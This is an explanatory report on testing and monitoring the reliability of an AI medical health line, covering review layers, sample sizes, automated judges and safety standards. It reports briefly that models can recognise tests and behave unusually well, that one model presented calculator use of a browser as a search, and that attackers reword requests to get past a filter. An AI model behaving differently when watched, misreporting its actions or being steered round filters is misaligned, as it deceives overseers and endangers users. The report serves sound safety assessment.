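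An operator's check counts as a separate layer only if it is independent and complete. The operator must notice the problem, work out what to do and do it, but companies often consider only whether the operator will notice. HSE gives the check no credit if the operator relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm, or has other demands on their time. It also wants an analysis of the task and records of how well operators perform it. Chambers warns that studies done entirely at a desk often make wrong assumptions about what operators do.

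Suppose nurses on the health line correct 90% of the bad answers they read. If they independently reviewed every answer, the filter could miss 40% of the model's failures and the service would still meet its target, since 5% × 40% × 10% is 0.2%. But at three minutes per conversation, reviewing all 2,000,000 conversations would take 100,000 hours a year.

The obvious alternative is to have nurses read only the conversations that the filter flags. This changes the calculation, because they never see the bad answers it misses. With a filter that flags 80% of bad answers:

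failure rate = 5% × (1 − 80% × 90%) = 1.4%

A deployer that treated the nurses as an independent layer would calculate 5% × 20% × 10%, or 0.1%, and wrongly conclude that the service met its target. Even if the nurses never made a mistake, the filter would have to flag 96% of bad answers for the service to meet its 0.2% target.

A nurse who reads only the model's summary of a conversation is like an operator who relies on the control system's sensor. If the summary leaves out the user's arm pain, the nurse can't spot the error. Reviewers should therefore see the user's own words, preferably before the model's answer, so that the answer doesn't influence their judgement.

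### Review burden in the READY study

The amount of human review a service needs depends on how well it can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *READY or Not*, using 750 clinical audit cases and 16 AI systems. READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) is a testing framework from the company Scale AI. In a typical case, the system had to search a patient's record, decide whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and state how confident it was. The service would accept answers above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a human reviewer.

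The researchers chose each system's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. They calculated the reliability of the whole service as a weighted average:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

The researchers assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of the cases correctly, but no one reviewed them. The table shows some of the results for a reliability target of 76%. The last column gives the lowest reviewer success rate at which the service would still have met the researchers' standard of proof.

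| System | Correct without review | Sent to review | Reviewer success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence took only five values across all its cases, and no available threshold met the target without sending every case to a human. GPT-5.6 Luna would have missed the target if the reviewers' success rate had been just over one percentage point lower than assumed.

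Comparing systems at a single target can be misleading, because a system whose confidence moves in large steps may have to send far more cases to review than the target requires. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did, yet Qwen sent 61.9% of cases to review and MiniMax only 33.9%. The threshold available to Qwen gave an estimated reliability of 87.4%, well above the required level.

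The review burden rose steeply with the target. At 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to reviewers. Part of this increase comes from the study's method, because the researchers aimed five percentage points above each target when setting thresholds, to allow for chance. A target of 85% therefore meant aiming for 90%, which was also the success rate they assumed for reviewers. No system could exceed 90% overall, because the answers it accepted were never more than 90% accurate either.

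The same limit would apply to a health line that handed difficult conversations to nurses. Since the nurses would replace the model in those conversations, the overall failure rate would be an average of their failure rate and the model's, not a product. The service could meet a 0.2% target only if either the nurses or the model failed in no more than 0.2% of the conversations they handled. The nurses would also get the hardest cases, so their success rate in ordinary work might overstate how well they would do.

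Reviewers also have to be available whenever the service is running. If the health line sent 30% of its conversations to nurses, they would have 600,000 a year to read, which would take about 30,000 hours at three minutes each. GPT-5.5, one of Yang's judges, sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human instead of blocking them. Its failure rate was 1.4% if those 47 count as caught and 9.8% if they count as missed, as they could be when no reviewer is available. A health line whose nurses go home at night should calculate a separate failure rate for the hours when they are away.

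## Testing whether the target has been met

The health line's target is to mishandle no more than 0.2% of emergencies. To check it, the deployer can run a set of emergency conversations through the complete service and have clinicians judge each one. If the clinicians find no failures, the true failure rate could still be above zero, so the deployer needs to know how low a rate the result supports.

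### The rule of three

If a service fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually want 95% confidence, meaning that a service with a true failure rate at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing. They therefore solve:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

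*n* ≈ 3 / *p*

If a model has no failures in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A 0.2% target therefore needs about 1,500 trials without a failure. If testers find one failure, the test needs about 2,370 trials in total, and if they find two, it needs about 3,150.

A service that only just meets the target will nearly always fail such a test.

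| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 1,500 trials | Chance of at most one in 2,370 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 31% |
| 0.02% | 74% | 92% |

The deployer has to choose the length of the test before starting it. If the deployer plans 1,500 trials, sees one failure and then extends the test to 2,370, a service whose failure rate is exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its overall probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

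Judging 1,500 conversations at three minutes each takes about 75 hours. Collecting them takes longer, because the health line receives 1,500 emergencies in about eight weeks. The shop receives 100 a year and would have to wait 15 years, so it has to write its own test conversations or borrow some.

### How much a clean test should change anyone's mind

Kaur approaches the problem by comparing two possibilities: the harm rate is *p*, or it is half that. A clean trial is slightly more likely at the lower rate, so *n* clean trials multiply the odds in favour of the higher rate by:

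((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))ⁿ

The odds needed for release depend on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, the odds that it is unsafe should be no more than 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, Kaur calculates how many prompts a test must contain, all without a harmful answer:

| Harm rate to rule out | Clean prompts needed |
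|---|---|
| 1% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 |

The same formula gives a sample size of about 4,600 for the health line's 0.2% target, about three times what the rule of three gives. The sample is larger because the standard of proof is higher and the test has to distinguish a failure rate of 0.2% from 0.1%.

These numbers assume that, before testing, the service is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. They also assume that a safe model has exactly half the harm rate of an unsafe one, that trials are roughly independent, and that answers are scored by a fixed rule. If the deployer instead started with odds of ten to one that the service is safe, it would need about 2,300 clean trials instead of 4,600, but it would have to justify those odds with evidence from outside the test.

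Kaur assumes that a test can feasibly include at most 100,000 prompts. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 to the same standard would take about 921,000, so Kaur recommends other evidence for harms that rare. One option is a campaign by an expert to make the model fail. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign would provide about as much evidence as 4,400 prompts that produce no failures, at a rate of 0.1%. These percentages are illustrative, and few developers measure how often their experts succeed against a model known to be unsafe.

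### When the judge makes mistakes

Many developers use a language model to judge test results because clinicians' time is expensive. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the failure rate that such a judge will report. With *s* for the share of bad answers it catches and *f* for the share of good answers it wrongly flags:

reported rate = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × true rate

Suppose the judge catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If the true failure rate is 0.2%, the judge would flag 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.002, or about 1.18%, of all answers. A service that just meets a 0.2% target would therefore appear to fail almost six times as often as the target allows. In 1,500 trials, the judge would flag about 18 answers, of which about 15 would be good.

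The deployer can estimate the true rate with the correction the health line used earlier to count emergencies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the judge's two error rates from answers that people have also labelled, and widens the confidence interval to allow for errors in those estimates.

For rare failures, the result depends heavily on *f*, the rate at which the judge wrongly flags good answers. A reported failure rate of 1.18% implies a true rate of 0.42% if *f* is 0.8%, and a rate slightly below zero if *f* is 1.2%. Feng and colleagues allow for uncertainty in *f* by lowering the pass mark. If people had labelled 1,000 good answers to measure *f*, the service would pass under their formula only if the judge flagged less than about 0.66% of its answers, however many the judge read. Even a flawless service would normally fail,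 because the judge would flag 1% of its answers. The deployer would need about 8,400 labelled good answers to give a flawless service an even chance of passing, so it would do better to have clinicians judge the 1,500 emergencies directly. Automated judges are more useful when the limit is lenient, and one of the paper's main illustrations uses a limit of 25%.

On the health line, the judge could instead act as a first reader, with clinicians checking everything it flags. The clinicians would weed out the false alarms, so the only remaining errors would be bad answers the judge missed. If the judge really catches 90% of bad answers, about 1,660 trials without a confirmed failure provide as much evidence as 1,500 that clinicians read in full, and the clinicians have only about 17 answers to check. If it catches half, the test needs 3,000 trials. The deployer has to measure the share the judge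 catches on the service's own bad answers, which may take months to collect.

A judge's accuracy can also change with the model it is judging. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) scores judges by adding the share of correct answers they accept to the share of incorrect answers they reject, then subtracting one, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 on answers from one model and 0.18 on answers from another. In one comparison, correcting both models' results with the same judge error rates led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the worse model was better. A deployer that changes its model should therefore measure its judge's accuracy again.

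### Trials that are not independent

Test sets often contain many versions of the same situation. If a service handles one description of a stroke correctly, it will probably handle a light rewording correctly too, so the second trial adds little. Kaur uses a standard correction for this, in which *m* is the number of prompts in each group and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 to 1:

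effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If the 1,500 test emergencies are 60 situations with 25 wordings each, and *ρ* is 0.1, they provide about as much evidence as 440 independent trials. A test with no failures would then support an upper limit of roughly 0.7% on the failure rate, instead of 0.2%. The correction is approximate, but it shows why 1,500 different emergencies provide much stronger evidence than a few dozen paraphrased by a model.

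Sampling several responses to each prompt causes a similar problem. Kaur describes a test of Claude 2 in which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had led to at least one harmful response. Because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, nobody else can calculate the rate per response.

In a long conversation, each answer depends on those before it. If a model misdiagnoses a user with indigestion early on, it may repeat the mistake in every later reply. Each conversation should therefore count as one trial, so 150 conversations with ten replies each make 150 trials, not 1,500. If the service remembers earlier conversations, all of one user's conversations may have to count as a single trial. Kaur also counts it as one trial when an expert sends a hundred probes, adapting each to the last reply.

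### Matching the tests to real traffic

Software engineers call the mix of requests that users actually send the operational profile. A test supports a claim about the service only if its cases follow that mix or the deployer reweights them to match. Kaur points out that a test with no failures on one mix puts no limit on the failure rate for another unless the tester can show how the two are related.

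An earlier section used weights to estimate an average failure rate from several types of emergency. Weighting also affects how much a clean test proves. In the worst case, all the remaining failures are in the type that the deployer has tested least for its share of traffic. The limit that a clean test supports is therefore:

limit ≈ 3 × the largest value of (share of traffic / number of tests)

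| Type of emergency | Share of emergencies | Tests in plan A | Tests in plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| User states the symptoms plainly | 80% | 500 | 1,200 |
| User plays them down | 15% | 500 | 500 |
| User mentions them in passing | 5% | 500 | 500 |
| Limit supported by a clean test | | 0.48% | 0.2% |

Plan A's 1,500 tests don't show whether the target has been met, because plain descriptions make up most of the traffic but only a third of the tests. Adding difficult cases is worthwhile as long as they don't replace the common ones.

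A deployer that already has traffic can replay it to test a new model before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They ran automated graders on these replies to predict how often the model would misbehave in each of 20 ways. After release, they checked the predictions by running the same graders on real traffic.

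Researchers at OpenAI compared replay with the company's usual tests, which reuse conversations that earlier models handled badly. Among the kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted a rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests. Its predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, it was no better overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Its largest error was in predicting how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, a 21-fold error. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real service, such as how tools behaved.

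Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested and behave unusually well as a result. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real traffic, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests and about 5% of real conversations as tests. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

Replaying last year's emergencies would be a good way to test a new model for the health line before release. If the predicted failure rate could be wrong by a factor of two, it would have to be well below 0.1% to support the 0.2% target. A new service has no traffic to replay, but it could start with public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and their average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Replay also keeps the user's earlier messages fixed, so it can't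 show how a user would have reacted to the new model's answers.

### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

A 0.2% target is modest by the standards of aviation, where some systems are allowed to fail only once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so observing one failure would take over a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

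Butler and Finelli also identified an exception. A system needs far less testing time if it receives few inputs and engineers can test it much faster than it normally runs. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing for the same level of reliability would take only about 16 days. A language model is closer to this exception than to a flight computer, because a deployer can run thousands of emergency conversations in parallel. But Butler and Finelli add that someone also has to determine whether each output is correct. For free-text medical advice, that usually takes much longer than generating the answer.

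Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior opinion should expect from software that has run without failure for a time *t*₀. The chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failure is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. If we count emergencies instead of hours, 1,500 trials without a failure give a 13% chance that the next 10,000 emergencies, a year's worth, will also have none. That is not a problem for the health line, whose target allows 20 failures a year, but the same trials would be weak evidence that some catastrophic answer will never occur.

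Stronger claims need strong evidence from other sources, such as a simple design or a long record with very similar products. Littlewood and Strigini found that even a good record with similar products adds only modest confidence, because nobody can measure how similar two programs are. Deployers of language models have the same problem when they cite the safety of the previous version.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the limit either. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less. In one command and control system, reaching an average running time between failures of 289 units took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching an average of 1,054 units took 70 times that long. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of the engineering standard IEC 61508 highly recommends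 statistical testing for software at safety integrity level 4, while another part acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### Estimating rare failures from fewer tests

Newer methods try to get more information from each test. If a model answers a prompt safely, an ordinary test records a success, whether the chance of a harmful answer was one in ten or one in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates that probability, *p*, for every prompt and converts it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The paper fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to predict the highest score in a much larger set of prompts.

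When one forecasting method used 900 prompts to predict risk across 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across tests of the riskiest prompt, it underestimated the risk 34% of the time. The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and a forecast based on ten scores can change a lot with a different sample. A deployer could use the method as an early warning, but a tenfold error is too large for checking whether a model meets a 0.2% limit.

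To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of a single harmful sentence rather than of harmful answers in general. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the general probability using importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then give each one less weight to compensate. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a hundredth of a failure. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and 500 samples can be enough to measure a probability of around one in 10,000.

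A very low failure estimate for one wording of a question doesn't establish that a model is safe on that subject. In the same study, Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings, the chance was 19%.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that alters a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and can estimate the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events in the paper's simplest setting, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used to alter the model. The paper tests it on only two small models, with events whose true probability could be checked, such as the appearance of particular words. *Measuring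 Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) searches for inputs on which a model is likely to fail, and reports that failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 between models that were all more than 99.9% accurate.

Most deployers use a model through a provider and can't alter its weights or internal activity. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs only the model's answers. It moves step by step towards prompts that produce worse behaviour, tracking how rare each step is, and can take as few as 200 queries. But it generates the prompts mathematically, and the study covers only excessively long and repetitive answers. Eshra and colleagues warn that the method's probabilities are not estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

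The health line could ask its provider to use importance sampling for the most severe hazards, such as encouraging an overdose. This would still require a representative set of prompts and a judge that rarely makes mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of good answers would make a one in 10,000 risk look about a hundred times higher than it is.

Another approach is to state how much a conclusion depends on prior beliefs. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts with a range of beliefs about the failure rate, updates each one with the test results and reports the resulting range. It also weights each type of task by how often users request it, and uses results on one subject to inform estimates for closely related ones.

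Suppose a clinician and an engineer both start by treating every failure rate as equally likely. The engineer then adds 1,000 imagined emergencies without a failure to the service's record because a similar model did well, while the clinician, who has seen it fail, adds 500 with one failure. After 1,500 real trials without a failure, the engineer puts the chance that the service meets its 0.2% target at 99%, and the clinician puts it at 91%. The board learns more from seeing both figures than from seeing their average. The method assumes that every task starts in a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so it doesn't suit long conversations.

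### Monitoring the service in use

A test result applies only to the service and its users at the time of the test. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt explain some of this variation, but a deployer that tests only before launch would miss it whatever the cause.

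The health line receives about 167,000 conversations a month, including about 830 emergencies. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain only about five emergencies. If a classifier catches 90% of emergencies and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other conversations, it will flag about 1,600 a month, which nurses can read in about 80 hours.

Reviewers who read only the conversations the classifier flags would not see the 80 or so emergencies it misses, which may well include those the model also misunderstood. Reading the other conversations at random would be impractical, since only one in 2,000 is an emergency. The deployer needs a method that works differently from the classifier, such as searching for symptom words, asking users the next day what happened, or collecting reports from local hospitals. Complaints alone are not enough, because a user who took bad advice may never connect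 it with the harm.

Two searches also allow an estimate of the failures that neither found. Suppose the nurses find 12 mishandled emergencies in a year, follow-up messages reveal eight, and four appear on both lists. The messages revealed four of the nurses' 12, or a third. If they revealed a third of all failures, their eight cases imply a total of 24. The two lists contain 16 different cases, so about eight remain unknown. This assumes that the searches are independent. If both tend to find the same obvious cases, the true number is higher.

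The deployer also needs an alarm limit, the number of failures that triggers action. At the 0.2% target, the health line mishandles an average of 1.7 emergencies a month, so two or three in a month would not be unusual. The table shows an alarm set at five, assuming that the deployer finds every failure.

| True failure rate | Average failures a month | Chance of an alarm in a given month |
|---|---|---|
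| 0.1% | 0.8 | 0.2% |
| 0.2% | 1.7 | 3% |
| 0.4% | 3.3 | 24% |
| 0.6% | 5 | 56% |
| 2% | 16.7 | Over 99.9% |

The alarm would quickly catch a tenfold rise but would take about four months on average to catch a doubling. A second alarm, set at 30 failures in a year, would help catch slower changes. A service at the target would set it off in about 2% of years, and one that failed twice as often would set it off in about 95%.

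Events that happen more often than failures reaching users can give an earlier warning. If the model drafts 500 bad answers a year and a filter catches 480, it should catch about 40 a month. A sudden fall to 20 could mean the model has improved or the filter is failing, and staff should find out which within days.

The deployer should decide in advance what an alarm will trigger, such as a return to the previous model or a fixed message that sends every possible emergency to urgent care. Clinicians should also investigate any failure that causes serious harm, even if the monthly count is normal.

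### What to test again after a change

Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, with no limit to how much worse the new one could be. They think confidence in a fix can come only from running the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. The risk is greater with a language model because every line of the system prompt can influence every answer. For example, an instruction to keep answers about colds short might also make the model leave out advice to call an ambulance.

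| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New model, or new version of the same model | Repeat the full test and measure the judge's errors again |
| New system prompt, filter or blocking threshold | Repeat the full test for severe hazards, and check refusals |
| New judge | Have clinicians label a fresh set of answers |
| New users, language or feature | Measure the new mix of traffic and test any new types of request |
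| No announced change | Run a fixed set of conversations every week to detect silent changes by the provider |

A change in users doesn't always require new trials. Suppose that after plan B's clean test, the share of users who play down their symptoms rises from 15% to 40% and the share who state them plainly falls to 50%. The limit the test supports rises from 0.2% to 0.24%, and 100 more clean trials on played-down symptoms would bring it back to 0.2%. But if the line starts serving Polish speakers, it will need trials in Polish, because English trials can't measure how it handles emergencies in Polish.

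The deployer can reuse its 1,500 emergencies for a new version only if nobody has used them to improve the service. Once engineers have rewritten the prompt to fix a failed case, passing that case shows only that the fix worked there. Collecting a new set takes eight weeks of traffic, so a deployer that tunes on its test cases can replace them about six times a year. It can make each set last longer by giving engineers separate cases to work with and grouping minor changes into one release.

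Releasing a new version to a few users first is sensible but provides little evidence about rare failures. If 5% of the health line's users receive it, they will describe about 42 emergencies in a month. Even a version that mishandles 2% of emergencies, ten times the target, would have a 43% chance of mishandling none that month.

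## Where the method fails for open-ended systems

Engineers developed this method, which divides a reliability target among safeguards, in plants that perform a few known functions. It relies on five assumptions that suit a chemical reactor, but none fully holds for a language model that answers questions on any subject. A deployer can satisfy some of the assumptions by changing the service but has to work without the others.

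### Listing the hazards

A team can examine every pipe and vessel in a reactor, but it cannot list everything a person might type into a language model. Users of the health line will ask it to identify a mushroom, interpret a scan or decide whether human heart tablets are safe for a dog.

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, point out that conventional risk analysis needs a complete list, because it calculates the total as a sum:

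total risk per year = sum over all events of (frequency per year × harm per event)

An event that nobody listed adds nothing to the sum, as if it could never happen.

Even aircraft engineers find that the hardest part is getting the safety requirements right. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) reports that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that a system met its safety requirements. The requirements themselves were at fault, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, where they didn't deal with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. The provider of a general model doesn't know where customers will use it, so the hazard analysis falls to whoever builds the particular service.

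That builder can shorten the list by narrowing the service to an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is designed and shown to work. The idea comes from self-driving cars. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that a general model has too many uses for anyone to evaluate its risks without such a domain. Aviation regulators approve particular aircraft designs, not vehicles in general. Khlaaf would define a domain by features such as its subject, its users and how information enters and leaves the system, and would assess each intended use separately.

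The health line's domain might include symptoms and medicines in people but exclude scans, cancer treatment and animals. A narrow domain also removes some hazards entirely. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a medical service that has no need to ask its model about chemical weapons and should be unable to do so.

A conversation has no visible boundary like a motorway exit, so the deployer needs a classifier to detect when a user has left the domain. Suppose 10% of the health line's 2,000,000 conversations a year are outside its domain and the classifier misses 5% of those. The model will then answer 10,000 conversations on subjects it has not been tested on. If the classifier also turns away 1% of the conversations that belong in the domain, those refusals alone will reach the health line's ceiling.

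People in danger will raise subjects that the deployer has excluded. For example, a customer may tell a shop's chatbot that their father has collapsed. A self-driving car that leaves the conditions it was designed for can usually pull over, but a chat service may have no equivalent safe state. The service needs at least a fixed message that tells people where to get help.

Nuclear engineers handle the endless variety of events within a domain by designing for the worst credible ones, such as the largest tsunami that could reach the plant. A plant that withstands that wave will withstand smaller ones. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying this with AI, though they doubt that anyone could list enough events to cover the possibilities. Another difficulty is that a language model may pass a hard test and still fail an easier one. The health line's model might respond well to a drunk man who types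 four words but fail a calm nurse who describes her symptoms in professional shorthand.

### A steady failure rate

Khlaaf criticises AI researchers for borrowing methods from hardware safety, such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each part could fail and what would follow. These methods depend on measured rates of random failure. Software fails because of faults in its design, so Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure its safety this way, and trying to do so does little to uncover those faults. Machine learning makes both problems worse because its systems are larger and less predictable.

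Khlaaf is right that a language model has no failure rate of its own. A service has a failure rate only for a given mix of requests. Suppose the health line's model mishandles 5% of heatstroke cases and 0.1% of other emergencies. In an ordinary week, heatstroke makes up 1% of emergencies and the overall failure rate is about 0.15%. In a heatwave, the same model's rate rises to 0.59%, nearly three times the target, because heatstroke makes up 10% of emergencies.

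The deployer can allow for this by calculating a limit from the worst plausible mix. If heatstroke could reach 10% of emergencies, the model may mishandle at most 1.1% of heatstroke cases. This protects against changes the deployer has thought of, but offers little protection against a new drug or disease.

The same failure rate can also come from very different sets of faults. Bloomfield and Rushby take an example from Koopman, who works on self-driving car safety. The last row of the table is an addition and assumes that engineers fix each fault perfectly once it appears.

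| | Few faults | Many faults |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each one causes a failure | Once in 100 million demands | Once in 100 billion demands |
| Overall failure rate | One in a million | One in a million |
| Faults seen after a billion demands | Practically all | About 1% |
| Failure rate after fixing them | Close to zero | Still about one in a million |

Bloomfield and Rushby expect general models to resemble the right-hand column, where minor failures become rarer as models improve but serious ones persist. They offer no data for this. OpenAI has reported falls in bad responses, but these fit either column because the figures don't separate new kinds of failure from repeats. A deployer can check its own incident records to see which column fits. If nearly every serious failure is of a new kind, fixing them one by one will achieve little.

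### Demand that responds to the safeguard

In a chat service, a safeguard affects how often it is needed, because people learn from how it behaves. By contrast, a better relief valve doesn't change how often a reactor overheats.

Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts to get instructions for a fatal overdose. Someone who tries 100 different wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting through. If they then post the wording online, others will copy it. The filter could then miss nearly every real attack while still stopping 99% of the attacks in an old test set. Gutfraind and Bier consider probabilistic risk analysis particularly impractical against such opponents, though they argue this without measuring it. The IEC draft requires engineers to consider malicious actions when they analyse hazards, but leaves the protective measures largely to security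 standards.

Honest users adapt too. Kireyev found that many reword a refused request. People also rely more on a service that has worked well for them. Suppose the health line halves its failure rate from 0.4% to 0.2%, and its better reputation triples the number of emergencies users bring to it, from 10,000 to 30,000 a year. Mishandled emergencies then rise from 40 to 60 a year. Care-home staff might also start using the line, which was meant for the public, to make decisions about residents' medicines.

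For honest users, the deployer can recalculate the limit whenever demand changes. With 30,000 emergencies a year, the health line's limit falls from 0.2% to about 0.07%. Recalculating the limit doesn't work for attackers, so the deployer does better to restrict how often they can try and what they can gain. Suspending an account after five blocked requests would cut an attacker's chance of success in the example from 63% to about 5%, although a determined attacker will open more accounts.

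### Harm of no fixed size

Engineers can estimate how far the heat from a burning tank will reach, but the harm from a language model's answer depends on who reads it and what they do next. Advice to rest and drink water is fine for someone with a cold but could be fatal for someone with sepsis. The earlier calculations dealt with this by using an average chance that a bad answer causes harm, which is adequate when many users each face a separate and roughly similar risk.

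The method works less well when harm builds up over many answers. If an assistant praises a teenager's smaller meals thirty times in a month, a reviewer might pass each answer, and the measured rate of harmful output would be zero. To detect this harm, the deployer would have to follow a sample of users over several weeks. It could then set a limit on the share whose eating gets worse, compared with similar people who don't use the service.

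Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that minor risks may become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale. They ask how society should compare a large volume of small harms, such as distress caused by chatbots, with pollution and injuries from an AI-controlled chemical plant. They give no figures. Better measurement alone wouldn't settle the comparison, because it also depends on values.

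An average can also hide a rare disaster. Suppose that, on average, once every 200 years a faulty update makes the health line give the same fatal advice for a month before anyone notices, and 200 people die. That adds an average of one death a year, as much as the board tolerates from everything else. Yet the service has a 95% chance of getting through its first ten years without such an event.

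No practical test could confirm the figure of once in 200 years, but the deployer can reduce the number of deaths. If it detects and withdraws a bad update within a day, about seven people die instead of 200. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "resilience" for this kind of planning, and recommend it for new technologies where people can tolerate some failures while they learn. They don't consider it enough for irreversible, society-wide harms.

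### Confidence from careful development

Aircraft manufacturers can't test for long enough to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, so they also rely on how they develop the software. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how to combine this evidence with test results. On its own, a record of *n* hours without failure gives only an even chance of another *n*. If engineers also have good reason to be 95% confident that the software contains no faults, the same record makes another 10*n* hours without failure likely. An aircraft that must fly safely for 100,000 hours in its first year then needs only 10,000 hours of testing, and the first year's record supports a prediction for the second.

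The 95% comes from specifying what the software must do and checking the design against the specification. Nobody can do this for a language model. As Khlaaf puts it, the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Engineers could check every line of the training code and still not know how the model will answer a mother who asks about her baby's rash. Khlaaf adds that several established ways of checking software, such as formal verification, don't carry over to trained models, and that equivalents are missing or still in development.

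Bloomfield and Rushby agree that developers can't rely mainly on keeping faults out of a model. They argue this partly because language models work by statistical association and don't understand the world, a view they qualify and one that has become harder to defend as models have improved. But their conclusion doesn't depend on that view, because even if a model understood medicine very well, an outsider could still have no specification to check it against.

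Some methods provide weaker grounds for confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest repeating a decision with the person's race or gender changed and comparing the results. The health line could describe the same chest pain to the model twice, once with a male patient and once with a female patient, and see whether it sends both to hospital. A difference would reveal a fault, but identical answers wouldn't rule out other faults.

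### What the standards allow

The three technology classes in the IEC draft come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). One system can contain elements of several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, which existing standards cover, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III. The report also notes that some safety standards explicitly forbid the use of AI.

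The report also classifies AI by its role. The examples in the last column are new.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the health line |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of a safety-related system | The model decides who needs an ambulance |
| B | Used only to develop the safety-related system | A model helps engineers write the emergency filter |
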